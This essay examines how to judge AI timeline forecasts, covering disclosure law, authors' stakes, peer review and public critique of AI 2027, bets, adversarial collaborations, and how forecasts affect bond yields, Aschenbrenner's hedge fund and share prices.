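US law treats a forecast in an offering document much more strictly than one in a blog post. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false or misleading statement in its registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

Companies that already report to the SEC have more freedom. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour that protects them from private lawsuits, though not from SEC cases, over forward-looking statements such as forecasts and plans. A company can use it by labelling the statement as forward-looking and adding meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, an investor who sues has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

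Congress excluded IPOs from the safe harbour, partly because investors know less about a company new to the market. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to write "could" and "may" and to list every danger it could think of, since even without the safe harbour, courts can dismiss a claim when a company gave specific warnings beside its forecast. Now that its shares trade, it can publish bolder forecasts with more protection. Readers who compare its statements from before and after November 2026 should allow for this change in legal protection.

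Other rules limit what a company may say to promote its shares before an IPO. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited these quiet-period rules when it declined to comment on the filing. Outsiders therefore had less chance to question the company while it was seeking their investment.

Independent writers face far fewer requirements. Anyone who gives investment advice for pay normally has to register with the SEC and tell clients about conflicts of interest, but the law exempts publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications with a general and regular circulation. The Supreme Court interpreted this exemption broadly in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had kept publishing stock market newsletters after the SEC revoked his firm's registration because of his criminal convictions. The court allowed him to continue because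 the newsletters gave subscribers general rather than personal advice.

A newsletter writer who predicts that AI will ruin software companies usually doesn't have to register as an adviser, and has no general duty to publish a list of holdings. Fraud law still applies, and a writer paid by a company to promote its shares has to disclose the payment. The exemption from registration might not cover a one-off essay timed to move a share price, because the court distinguished disinterested commentary from promotion. Most academic journals ask authors to declare competing interests, but readers of an unreviewed forecast often have to look for them in the author's biography, a donor list or a fund's filings.

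### Statements that cost their authors something

People are usually more believable when they say something that hurts them. American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, for example, but can admit one if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to their interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Economists have a related idea called a costly signal, which is an action that is worthwhile for someone who holds a particular belief but not for someone who is only pretending to hold it.

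Kokotajlo gave such a signal when he left OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated his equity at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the policy in May, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel their equity, so he kept his.

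His refusal is still strong evidence that he cared about being free to criticise OpenAI, because he couldn't have counted on that outcome at the time. It isn't evidence that his dates are right, since people often make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. The refusal also improved his reputation, which now helps his forecasts spread. If he has kept the equity, he too benefits when investors expect rapid progress. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $86 billion in early 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025.

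Anthropic's spending may also indicate what its managers expect from AI. Observer reports that the company disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Managers who privately expected AI to stall probably wouldn't sign such contracts. But shareholders will bear much of the cost if the managers are wrong, and the contracts could pay off through ordinary demand for AI even if AGI never arrives. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. Those shares were worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, little more than 1% of the founders' holdings, so they still have a lot of money at stake in the company.

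Wennerberg looks at people's behavior for signs that they believe their own forecasts. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that AI misalignment will prevent people from living normally within a year at perhaps 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Both wrote calmly, and Wennerberg argues that most people who believed such things would find it impossible to stay calm. By contrast, few would doubt the sincerity of the Stop AI activists who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates.

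But he accepts that the researchers are sincere, and explains their calm as a discipline their community values. That seems likely, since doctors and soldiers also learn to discuss death calmly. The activists have given up more than the researchers, but that doesn't help a reader judge whether 10% or 20% is the right number.

### How far to discount a claim

A stake makes a claim less informative, but it doesn't make the opposite more likely. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that AI will automate most AI research within three years, and an executive with valuable shares announces that it will. The executive would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 75% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the reader's probability should become

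$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.75} \approx 0.34.$$

If an equally well-informed author with no stake would make the same prediction 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, their announcement should raise the probability from 30% to 63%. The executive's announcement is much weaker evidence, but it still doesn't lower the probability below 30%. A reader who takes a self-interested prediction as proof of the opposite is also mistaken.

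Readers can also misjudge the direction of the bias. In August, for example, a suspicious reader might have adjusted down Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research, when the company's private estimate was actually higher. Anthropic had an interest in looking capable and another in not alarming regulators, and nobody outside the company could tell which was stronger.

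## Checking a forecast outside a journal

### How reliable is peer review?

A journal or conference would not necessarily have caught the errors in an unreviewed forecast, though people who distrust such forecasts often assume it would. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice tested how consistently its reviewers judge papers. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two committees that worked independently. Both committees accepted 22 of the papers and both rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43 (26%). If they had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed about roughly 64. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

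The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 203 of them (23%). The chairs estimated that a second round of reviewing would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had received. The reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores got more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

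Peer reviewers can miss most of the errors in a paper. In a 2008 study at the BMJ, a medical journal, Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into a paper and sent it to about 600 reviewers, who found an average of 2.6, or 29%. If three reviewers each have a 29% chance of noticing a given error and work independently, all three will miss it 36% of the time. Reviewers also seldom run an author's code, and one of the worst errors in *AI 2027*'s timelines model was in its code.

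### Who checked *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues asked for criticism before publishing the scenario and report feedback from over 100 people. The AI Futures Project puts the number of reviewers in the hundreds on its *About Us* page and thanks nearly 80 by name, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the economist Anton Korinek and Gary Marcus. Hardly any journal article gets that many readers before it appears.

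However, most of these people read the story, not the model behind the date. Lifland later said he had sent the timelines model's description to everyone who received the later drafts, but he thought almost none of them had looked at it. The team had put only about 5% as much effort into the model as into the scenario. Forecasters from FutureSearch studied the model, but Lifland had mainly asked them to estimate its inputs, not to judge its structure. FutureSearch (2025) expected slower progress, partly because some experiments take weeks or months, and the team published this disagreement beside its own numbers. None of the draft readers raised the problems that outsiders found later. An author who relies on comments from invited readers should record who read which part.

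The team also offered critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It published the model's code, so anyone could test it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2025 | The team publishes the scenario and the model |
| Within weeks | Peter Johnson shows that the model hardly responds to its starting point |
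| 8 June | A revised model appears on the website without an announcement |
| Later in June | titotal publishes a long critique |
| December | The team reports a bug that titotal's tests had exposed |
| 31 December | A new model replaces the old one |

Johnson was the Reddit user who had tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied to him within weeks of publication, admitting that they had built the superexponential trend in a quick and dirty way. Lifland told AXRP that Johnson had found problems before titotal did but had not written a long post about them. The critique by titotal became much better known.

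The AI 2027 team paid two critics $500 each, and most of the corrections to its timelines forecast came from them. Lifland and his colleagues report the combined effect of the corrections in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections moved the time-horizon version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

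Publishing the code made this possible, but didn't guarantee that readers would find the flaws. *The practical value of flawed models* is by a reader who had also experimented with the code. This reader distrusted superexponential growth enough to set its probability to about zero, but still missed many of the problems titotal found. The team itself had not run the model backwards before publication to see whether it fitted the past.

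Public review also nearly missed the bug after titotal had exposed it. In their first reply in June, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that they had not had time to look closely at titotal's section on how AI speeds up research and probably wouldn't get to it. The symptom of the bug was in that section. They also doubted that the critique would move their median significantly, though Lifland later withdrew that in a note. A journal editor could have refused to publish until they answered every point, but public critics have no such power, so authors can reply to whatever they find most interesting.

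### Did open criticism work?

The economist Tyler Cowen took titotal's critique of *AI 2027* as proof that he had been right to demand peer review for warnings about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was absurd, because a knowledgeable stranger had just reviewed the work in public and the forecasters had responded. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote. One of his readers replied that an independent editor could have arranged the same scrutiny before publication, and that most people who saw the forecast would never read the critique.

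Mowshowitz is right that the process found real errors and that the team corrected them. The process took months and cost $1,000, while the Grace survey took two years to get through a journal. It also brought in two critics the team had not chosen. Open criticism can correct forecasts of slow progress too. Kokotajlo recalls disputing a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI that running a transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computation than running GPT-4.

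But almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, before the revised model appeared. Many of them would have seen a probability for 2027 nearly twice as high as the corrected one. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, it found substantial errors in news reports about the change. titotal had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for it to fail, and examined the model only because the scenario kept spreading. Public criticism of this quality therefore tends to come after a forecast is famous, and an obscure forecast may never get it.

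Critics also choose which parts of a forecast to examine. Lifland was surprised that so many of the best criticisms concerned the timelines model, because he considered the takeoff model more important. The takeoff model did get one serious objection, from Steve Newman, who had read a draft of the scenario. The team had estimated that superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help and about a year with it. Newman put the speed-up at 250-fold, which is impossible if even 0.4% of the work can't go any faster. The team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that an AI better than every human researcher would leave no work that couldn't be sped up, though a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress. The argument continued in the comments, with no editor to settle it.

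A peer reviewer who asked to see the model run backward or from a different starting point would probably have found the two most serious problems, but three typical reviewers might not have asked. Machine learning researchers usually post their papers online before review, so the team could have published the scenario on the same day even with peer review. The realistic improvement would have been to pay Johnson and titotal, or people like them, to examine the model in March instead of rewarding them afterwards.

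### Bets

To make a bet, both sides must agree on an event, a deadline and usually a judge, which many forecasts don't specify. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited sceptics to bet against them and soon confirmed two wagers. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028. Accepting that bet made sense for someone with Kokotajlo's dates, but Lifland, whose median was 2030, should have expected to lose.

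Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like". According to the published terms, the team wins $800 if the new scenario is at least as accurate as of April 2028, and Kulveit wins $100 if it isn't. If $p$ is the chance that the team wins, it breaks even when

$$800p = 100(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 11\%.$$

The team should therefore accept even if it thinks it will probably lose. Yet the announcement calls the odds "criminal" and says the team is giving its money away. Unless this was a joke or the terms were printed the wrong way round, one of the scenario's authors thought the chance was below 11%.

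Marcus bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI won't be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. These odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident that AI will succeed, which is more confidence than most forecasters state in writing.

A bet on human extinction has to pay the person predicting it in advance, because nobody can collect afterward. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. The bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes, because the chance of catastrophe at which he would expect to break even depends on what he could earn on the money. With no return above inflation, he would need to put that chance at 50% or more. At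 5% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $189, and a 6% chance would be enough.

A bet can also be settled correctly without anyone learning why the loser was wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues found another limit. Most of the offers they received depended on whether an intelligence explosion happens in 2027 or 2028, so winning ten such bets would be little better evidence than winning one.

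### Opponents working together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what would count as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk in 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100.

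The worried group's median forecast of the long-term risk was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group moved substantially towards the other. Participants also looked for cruxes, defined in this study as questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point.

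The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might come. Weeks of discussion changed little, which makes it less likely that they disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments. The study can't establish which side is right, and its 22 selected participants are too few to represent everyone who holds either view.

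In a second exercise, in late 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor looked instead for points of agreement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another member of the *AI 2027* team. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, had argued that AI would change the economy gradually, like electricity or the internet. The five wrote a joint statement of what they all believed, but did not assign probabilities or set test questions.

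They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it came soon. They expected most existing benchmarks to saturate, but thought AI might still fail at mundane tasks and that strong AGI might not arrive this decade. They also agreed that nobody had worked out how to make AI reliably pursue its developers' goals, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

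The statement is most useful for working out which later events count as evidence. For example, both sides had expected results like the near-maximum FrontierMath scores of 2026, so those scores give little reason to favor either side, though many people took them as support for short timelines. The statement would have been even more useful if the five had also listed events on which their predictions differed.

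### Rules for unreviewed sources

In 2007 the IPCC reported that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. It cited a report by the conservation charity WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*. Glaciers of that size would need far longer to melt, and the IPCC expressed regret for the error in January 2010.

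The date came from an unreviewed source, but it had passed the IPCC's own review by experts and governments. The InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, examined the IPCC's procedures later that year. It found that reviewers had questioned the passage, but the people responsible for the chapter had not dealt with their comments properly.

The IPCC then tightened its rules. Its authors must give priority to peer-reviewed work and check the quality of anything else they cite. They must also provide reviewers with copies of sources that are hard to obtain. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs, social media and broadcasts are not acceptable at all. The WWF report could still have qualified under these rules, but an author would have had to trace the date to its origin.

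An AI assessment that copied the ban on blogs would exclude most of the forecasts that policymakers discuss, including all of the AI Futures Project's updates. The duty to check and share sources would be easier to adopt. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, cites many preprints and company papers. Its first full edition, in January 2025, put an asterisk beside references from AI companies and beside preprints with at least half their authors at such companies. The asterisk shows readers a possible conflict of interest, but not whether anyone has checked the work.

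arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, has become stricter. In October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers, which argue for a point of view, only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. Review at a conference workshop generally isn't enough. Its moderators could no longer cope with the number of submissions, many of which people had produced with language models. Papers that report new research are exempt, so a forecaster can still post a new model or survey there. Someone who argues for a date in an essay will probably use a blog instead, as most already do. The rule makes it harder for a weak essay to look like research, but doesn't provide anyone to check it.

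Sarma and colleagues propose that independent institutions test influential forecasting models as thoroughly as climate models and economic projections are tested. The testers would challenge the main assumptions, publish how the results change with different inputs, and compare predictions with outcomes as they occur. They should not work for the companies whose future the models forecast, and several institutions in universities, government and civil society should share the work so that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

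Such testers would need to do more than rerun an author's program. Anyone who reran the original *AI 2027* code would have reproduced its bug. Someone who wrote a new program from the written description might have noticed that the results differed. But even a perfect replication would have kept the authors' guesses about how much harder real work is than a benchmark, and those need a different kind of test. Nguyen and Fithian ran one on METR's time horizons by reproducing the chart and then replacing its main assumption. Nobody paid by the forecasters should have to decide whether to publish results that might embarrass them.

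## How forecasts affect investment

### From a forecast to a price

Investors pay for profits that a company has yet to earn, so a forecast can move a share price long before anyone knows whether the forecast is right. A forecast can change the profits investors expect, the rate at which they discount those profits, or what they think other investors will do.

A textbook formula covers the first two routes. If a share will pay $D$ next year, the payments grow at a rate $g$ for ever, and investors require a return of $r$, the price is

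$$P = \frac{D}{r-g}.$$

A share that will pay $5 next year is worth $100 if investors require an 8% annual return and expect the payment to grow 3% a year. A forecast that persuades them to expect 4% growth raises the price to $125. If the same forecast also raises the return they require to 9%, the price goes back to $100. Faster AI progress could plausibly raise both growth and required returns, so even someone who knew when AGI would arrive might not know whether to buy shares.

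A forecast can also affect investment without anyone believing it. An investor who thinks it is nonsense may still buy, expecting others to believe it and planning to sell before they stop. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared this to a newspaper contest in which readers win by guessing which faces the other readers will find prettiest. A famous forecast helps such investors coordinate, whether or not it is sound.

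### Do bond markets expect AGI?

If investors took AGI seriously, interest rates should show it. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. It starts from a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g$$

Here $\rho$ is people's preference for having things now, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction, $g$ is the growth of consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich later or don't expect to be alive, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates.

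If $\rho$ is 1%, $\gamma$ is 1, growth is 2% and nobody fears extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone expects AI to raise growth to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. It also rises to 11% if growth stays at 2% and people see an 8% yearly risk of extinction, so a high rate could mean either that investors expect faster growth or that they fear extinction.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used this reasoning to argue that investors saw little chance of AGI within twenty years. But low rates are weaker evidence of this than they look. Suppose investors in the example give the 10% boom a probability of 20%. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 at 3% and about $4 at 11%, so they would pay about $34 for it, a yield of 3.7%. This is below the probability-weighted average of the two rates, 4.6%, because most of the bond's expected value comes from the future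 without the boom, where people are poorer. Investors could therefore think AGI fairly likely even if long-term rates had risen by less than a percentage point.

Another approach is to measure how bond prices change after AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. According to the equation, yields would have risen if the news had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

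To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi moved the releases to random trading days 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same. They also adjusted for testing many bonds at once. Chance would produce a result as extreme as the real one about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time with 30 days either side.

They then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for AGI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13) around the time of each release. Almost all of the fall in yields came with the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, for which the chance figures were 0.7% and 4%.

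An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and the same pattern also appeared around the 2025 releases that brought the Metaculus date forward. But 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025, often only days apart, and removing two or three certain dates can make the result statistically insignificant. Yields also started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Leaks and early access could explain that, as Andrews and Farboodi suggest, but so could some unrelated influence.

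The meaning of the fall is harder to settle. If $\gamma$ is 2, their simplest model implies that an average release lowers expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. (The second number is twice the first because the equation multiplies growth by $\gamma$.) An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. It would be strange if signs of faster AI progress made investors expect less growth, and several economists have proposed other explanations:

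- AI may enrich people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out.
- Wealthy owners of AI companies may save most of their gains, which pushes interest rates down.
- Faster growth may improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. thetwocents, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, disputes on this basis that investors had lowered their growth expectations.

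Andrews and Farboodi also found that the gap between corporate and government yields narrowed slightly around the 17 releases, whereas it should have widened if only government bonds had become safer. The cost of insuring US government debt against default hardly changed. Both results count a little against the third explanation. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly behaved as they did on ordinary days, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. However, much of the gain could have gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no public share price at the time.

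*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by the economist Dan Björkegren, found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves and rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors may therefore care about who will own the technology as well as how soon it comes.

Bond investors do seem to react to AI progress. But low interest rates don't show that markets expect AGI to arrive late, because good AI news appears to lower rates.

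### Situational Awareness, the essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to profit directly from his AI forecast. He published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, shortly after he left OpenAI. In it, he compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a bright secondary-school pupil, and asked what another improvement of that size would bring.

The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms had added a similar gain. Together, these amounted to roughly a tenfold increase each year, or 10,000-fold over four years. Aschenbrenner also expected gains from removing practical limits on models, which he called unhobbling, for example by letting them use tools or work on a problem for longer. He concluded that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Millions of copies would then do a decade of research in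 a year and produce superintelligence.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the day his forecast was published, Aschenbrenner described it as "just the continuation of straight lines on a graph" (Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*). Continuing those lines would require investment, and he expected companies to be building a trillion-dollar cluster of computers by about 2030, with new power stations and chip factories to supply it.

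An investor could act on that last part alone, because companies trying to build AGI would have to buy chips, memory and electricity whether or not it arrived in 2027.

### Situational Awareness, the fund

In an interview, Aschenbrenner announced an investment firm named Situational Awareness, after his essay series on AI. His first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman. The firm became a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy investors and institutions that can borrow money and bet on falling prices.

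Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund had more than $1.5 billion in October 2025, according to Garfinkle (2025) in *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy*. Varun (2026), in the blog post *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, lists returns of 67%, 33% and 56% for the last three quarters of 2025. The fund peaked in mid-2026 at $40 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*, or about $45 billion according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*.

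| Date | Reported size or return |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Starts with about $100 million |
| October 2025 | More than $1.5 billion |
| End of June 2026 | $40–45 billion, up 439% since January |
| July 2026 | Loses 67% in a month |
| End of September 2026 | Up 88.5% since January |

A 67% loss on $40–45 billion is about $27–30 billion. Sen and Saini of Reuters reported on 31 July that the fund had sold most of its stock portfolio to Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund. According to Mint, it sold about $16 billion of shares in a single trade. PULSE's *Situational Awareness Not Target of Predatory Shorts, S3 Says* (2026), a digest of headlines, lists a Bloomberg report that Citadel gained 6% after the deal.

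Aschenbrenner had borrowed to enlarge his bets. For every $100 of investors' money at the start of July, he held $160 of shares and had bet $100 on other shares falling. In a general decline, gains on the bets against shares were supposed to offset losses on the shares he held. Instead, the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia, whose shares he held, fell 55–65%. Micron, a rival he had bet against, fell only about 30%, and several software and outsourcing companies he had bet against rose by up to 50%.

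A fund with $100 of its own money might own $160 of shares and bet against $100 of others. If the shares it owns fall 35% and those it has bet against rise 10%, it loses $56 on the first group and $10 on the second, or $66 in total. An investor who put $100 into the same shares without borrowing would lose $35. The fund would then have $34 of its own money supporting $104 of shares and $110 of opposing bets, and another fall of a third in the shares it owns would wipe out that $34. Lenders respond to losses like these by demanding more money as security (a margin call), and a fund that can't provide it has to sell at whatever price it can get.

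Crowding, where many funds hold the same positions, probably made the July crash worse. Varun quotes the New Yorker on the "Leopold trade", a common name in finance for buying suppliers of data centres and betting against vulnerable software companies. When one fund in a crowded trade is forced to sell, it pushes down the prices of what the others own, which forces some of them to sell too. Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a hostile article reposted from the finance site ZeroHedge, blames the crash on crowding and borrowing. According to the article, Aschenbrenner also said that nothing in the companies' underlying business triggered it.

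### Why the returns don't score the forecast

Some of the fund's investors made money on the same forecast that lost money for others, depending on when they invested. A client who invested $100 in January 2026 had about $539 at the end of June and $189 at the end of September. A client who invested $100 at the end of June had $35 at the end of September. Aschenbrenner's view of AI hadn't changed between the two dates, and the evidence for it hadn't changed nearly enough to justify such different results.

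The loss is little evidence about AGI because the essay's date for AGI was 2027, and memory-chip share prices in July 2026 could not show that date to be wrong. A fund that held the same opinions but had not borrowed would have lost money that month and kept its shares.

The fund's gains are slightly better evidence of Aschenbrenner's judgement of AI, because he had to correctly predict spending on AI infrastructure that most investors did not foresee. But the fund could profit from that spending even if the companies were wasting their money, as long as it sold before other investors noticed. Its returns also depended on which chip makers he chose and what he paid for their shares. Brier scores on dated predictions would be far better evidence of his judgement than the fund's returns.

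Elon Musk made much the same distinction in November. After mocking the fund on X, he wrote that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence but that timing matters enormously for an investor when prices swing so much, according to *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

### The letter of November 2026

On 24 November Aschenbrenner sent his investors a 167-page letter. The Wall Street Journal reported its account of the losses the next day, and a stock analyst later posted the whole letter online (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). A few pages explain what went wrong in July. Most of the rest is about the future, and its predictions are bolder than those from 2024.

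| Prediction | Date | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude fully automates half of Anthropic's research and development | June 2027 | Anthropic |
| Claude automates 95% of it | November 2027 | Anthropic |
| AI researchers better than any human | End of 2027 | AI companies, mainly |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn over $1 trillion a year | End of 2027 | Anyone with the companies' accounts |
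| Full superintelligence | 2028 | Depends on the definition |

Aschenbrenner's reasoning resembles that of the AI Futures Project. He thinks AI already helps with its own development, and expects as much progress in 2027 as in the previous three years combined. The dates for automating Anthropic come from fitting S-shaped curves to the company's data and extending them. But according to 凤凰网, the letter says that the last and most important curve is assumed rather than fitted. The 95% forecast therefore deserves much less confidence than its precise date suggests.

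The revenue forecast is the easiest to check. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October 2026, and professional investors expected $120–200 billion by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner describes two ways revenue could reach $1 trillion. AI companies could capture about 3% of the $30 trillion that the world pays its office workers. Or 50,000 people could each use $20 million of AI a year, which he says is what a typical Anthropic researcher uses now.

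Both sums are correct, but neither shows that the customers exist. Anthropic's researchers do not pay for the AI they use, so their use is a cost to the company. Hindustan Times used the second method for the most likely buyers. If every employee of the three largest hedge funds of one common type spent three times as much on AI as Aschenbrenner's staff do, AI companies would earn roughly $25 billion, or 2.5% of the target.

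Hindustan Times reports that Aschenbrenner thinks Anthropic alone could reach $1.2 trillion in revenue, about 15 times its October figure. That would require growth of almost 80% every quarter for 14 months. According to Freedom Bunker, revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, Anthropic would reach about $490 billion, still far more than professional investors expect. The $1 trillion forecast could therefore be far too high, and Aschenbrenner could still be right that the market is too cautious.

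He stands to gain a lot if readers believe him. Anthropic is the fund's largest private investment, worth 14.8 times what the fund paid, and his wife is chief of staff to Dario Amodei. According to Freedom Bunker, the letter discloses the relationship, says that the two do not discuss confidential information, and describes new checks on trading in Anthropic's shares. am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成* reports that the letter also calls current opportunities the best in the fund's history. The fund wasn't accepting new money at the time. But another ZeroHedge repost, Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026), quotes a letter sent on 24 July, days before the forced sale, that called it "a particularly good time to add funds".

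The November letter may have raised at least one share price by itself. Aschenbrenner expects spare computing power to become much more valuable, so he invested in Sharon, a little-known company that sells it. Its shares rose by more than 50% in the days after the letter spread online, which benefited the fund that had published the forecast. An investor with no opinion about superintelligence could have bought the shares just because so many other people were reading the letter.

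The fund has stopped borrowing and betting on falling prices, and Aschenbrenner has adopted the motto "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." 虎嗅网's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026) reports that the fund still holds options. An option to buy a share can multiply gains as borrowing does, but its owner can lose no more than the price of the option. This makes options better than borrowing for betting on an uncertain date, but they expire, so their owner can still lose everything they paid if a forecast comes true a year late.

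### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small firm founded by James van Geelen, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* in its newsletter. Van Geelen and Alap Shah, an investor, wrote it as a memo dated 30 June 2028 that looks back on two disastrous years. A note at the top described it as a scenario, not a prediction.

In the story, AI works even better than investors had hoped. Companies replace office workers with it, profits rise and share prices reach records. But the dismissed workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and buy more AI to save money. bianet's *Citrini'nin 2028 senaryosu* quotes the essay's example of a cluster of chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan but buys nothing. Loans that depended on software companies' revenue and professionals' salaries then go bad. By mid-2028 unemployment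 is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak.

American shares fell the next day. Kanchwala (2026), in *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral*, reports that the Dow Jones index fell 1.7% (822 points), the S&P 500 1% and the Nasdaq 1.1%, and says the essay directly contributed. TRT Haber's *Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu* reports falls of 13% for IBM, 6.6% for the delivery company DoorDash, and over 9% for the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler.

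Other news could explain much of this. On the previous Friday the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs. He announced a new global tariff of 10% the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. TRT Haber also cites uncertainty about trade policy as a cause. IBM had separate bad news on Monday, when Anthropic announced that Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language still used on many IBM mainframes. CrowdStrike and Zscaler sell computer security, and on Friday Anthropic had released a tool for finding security flaws.

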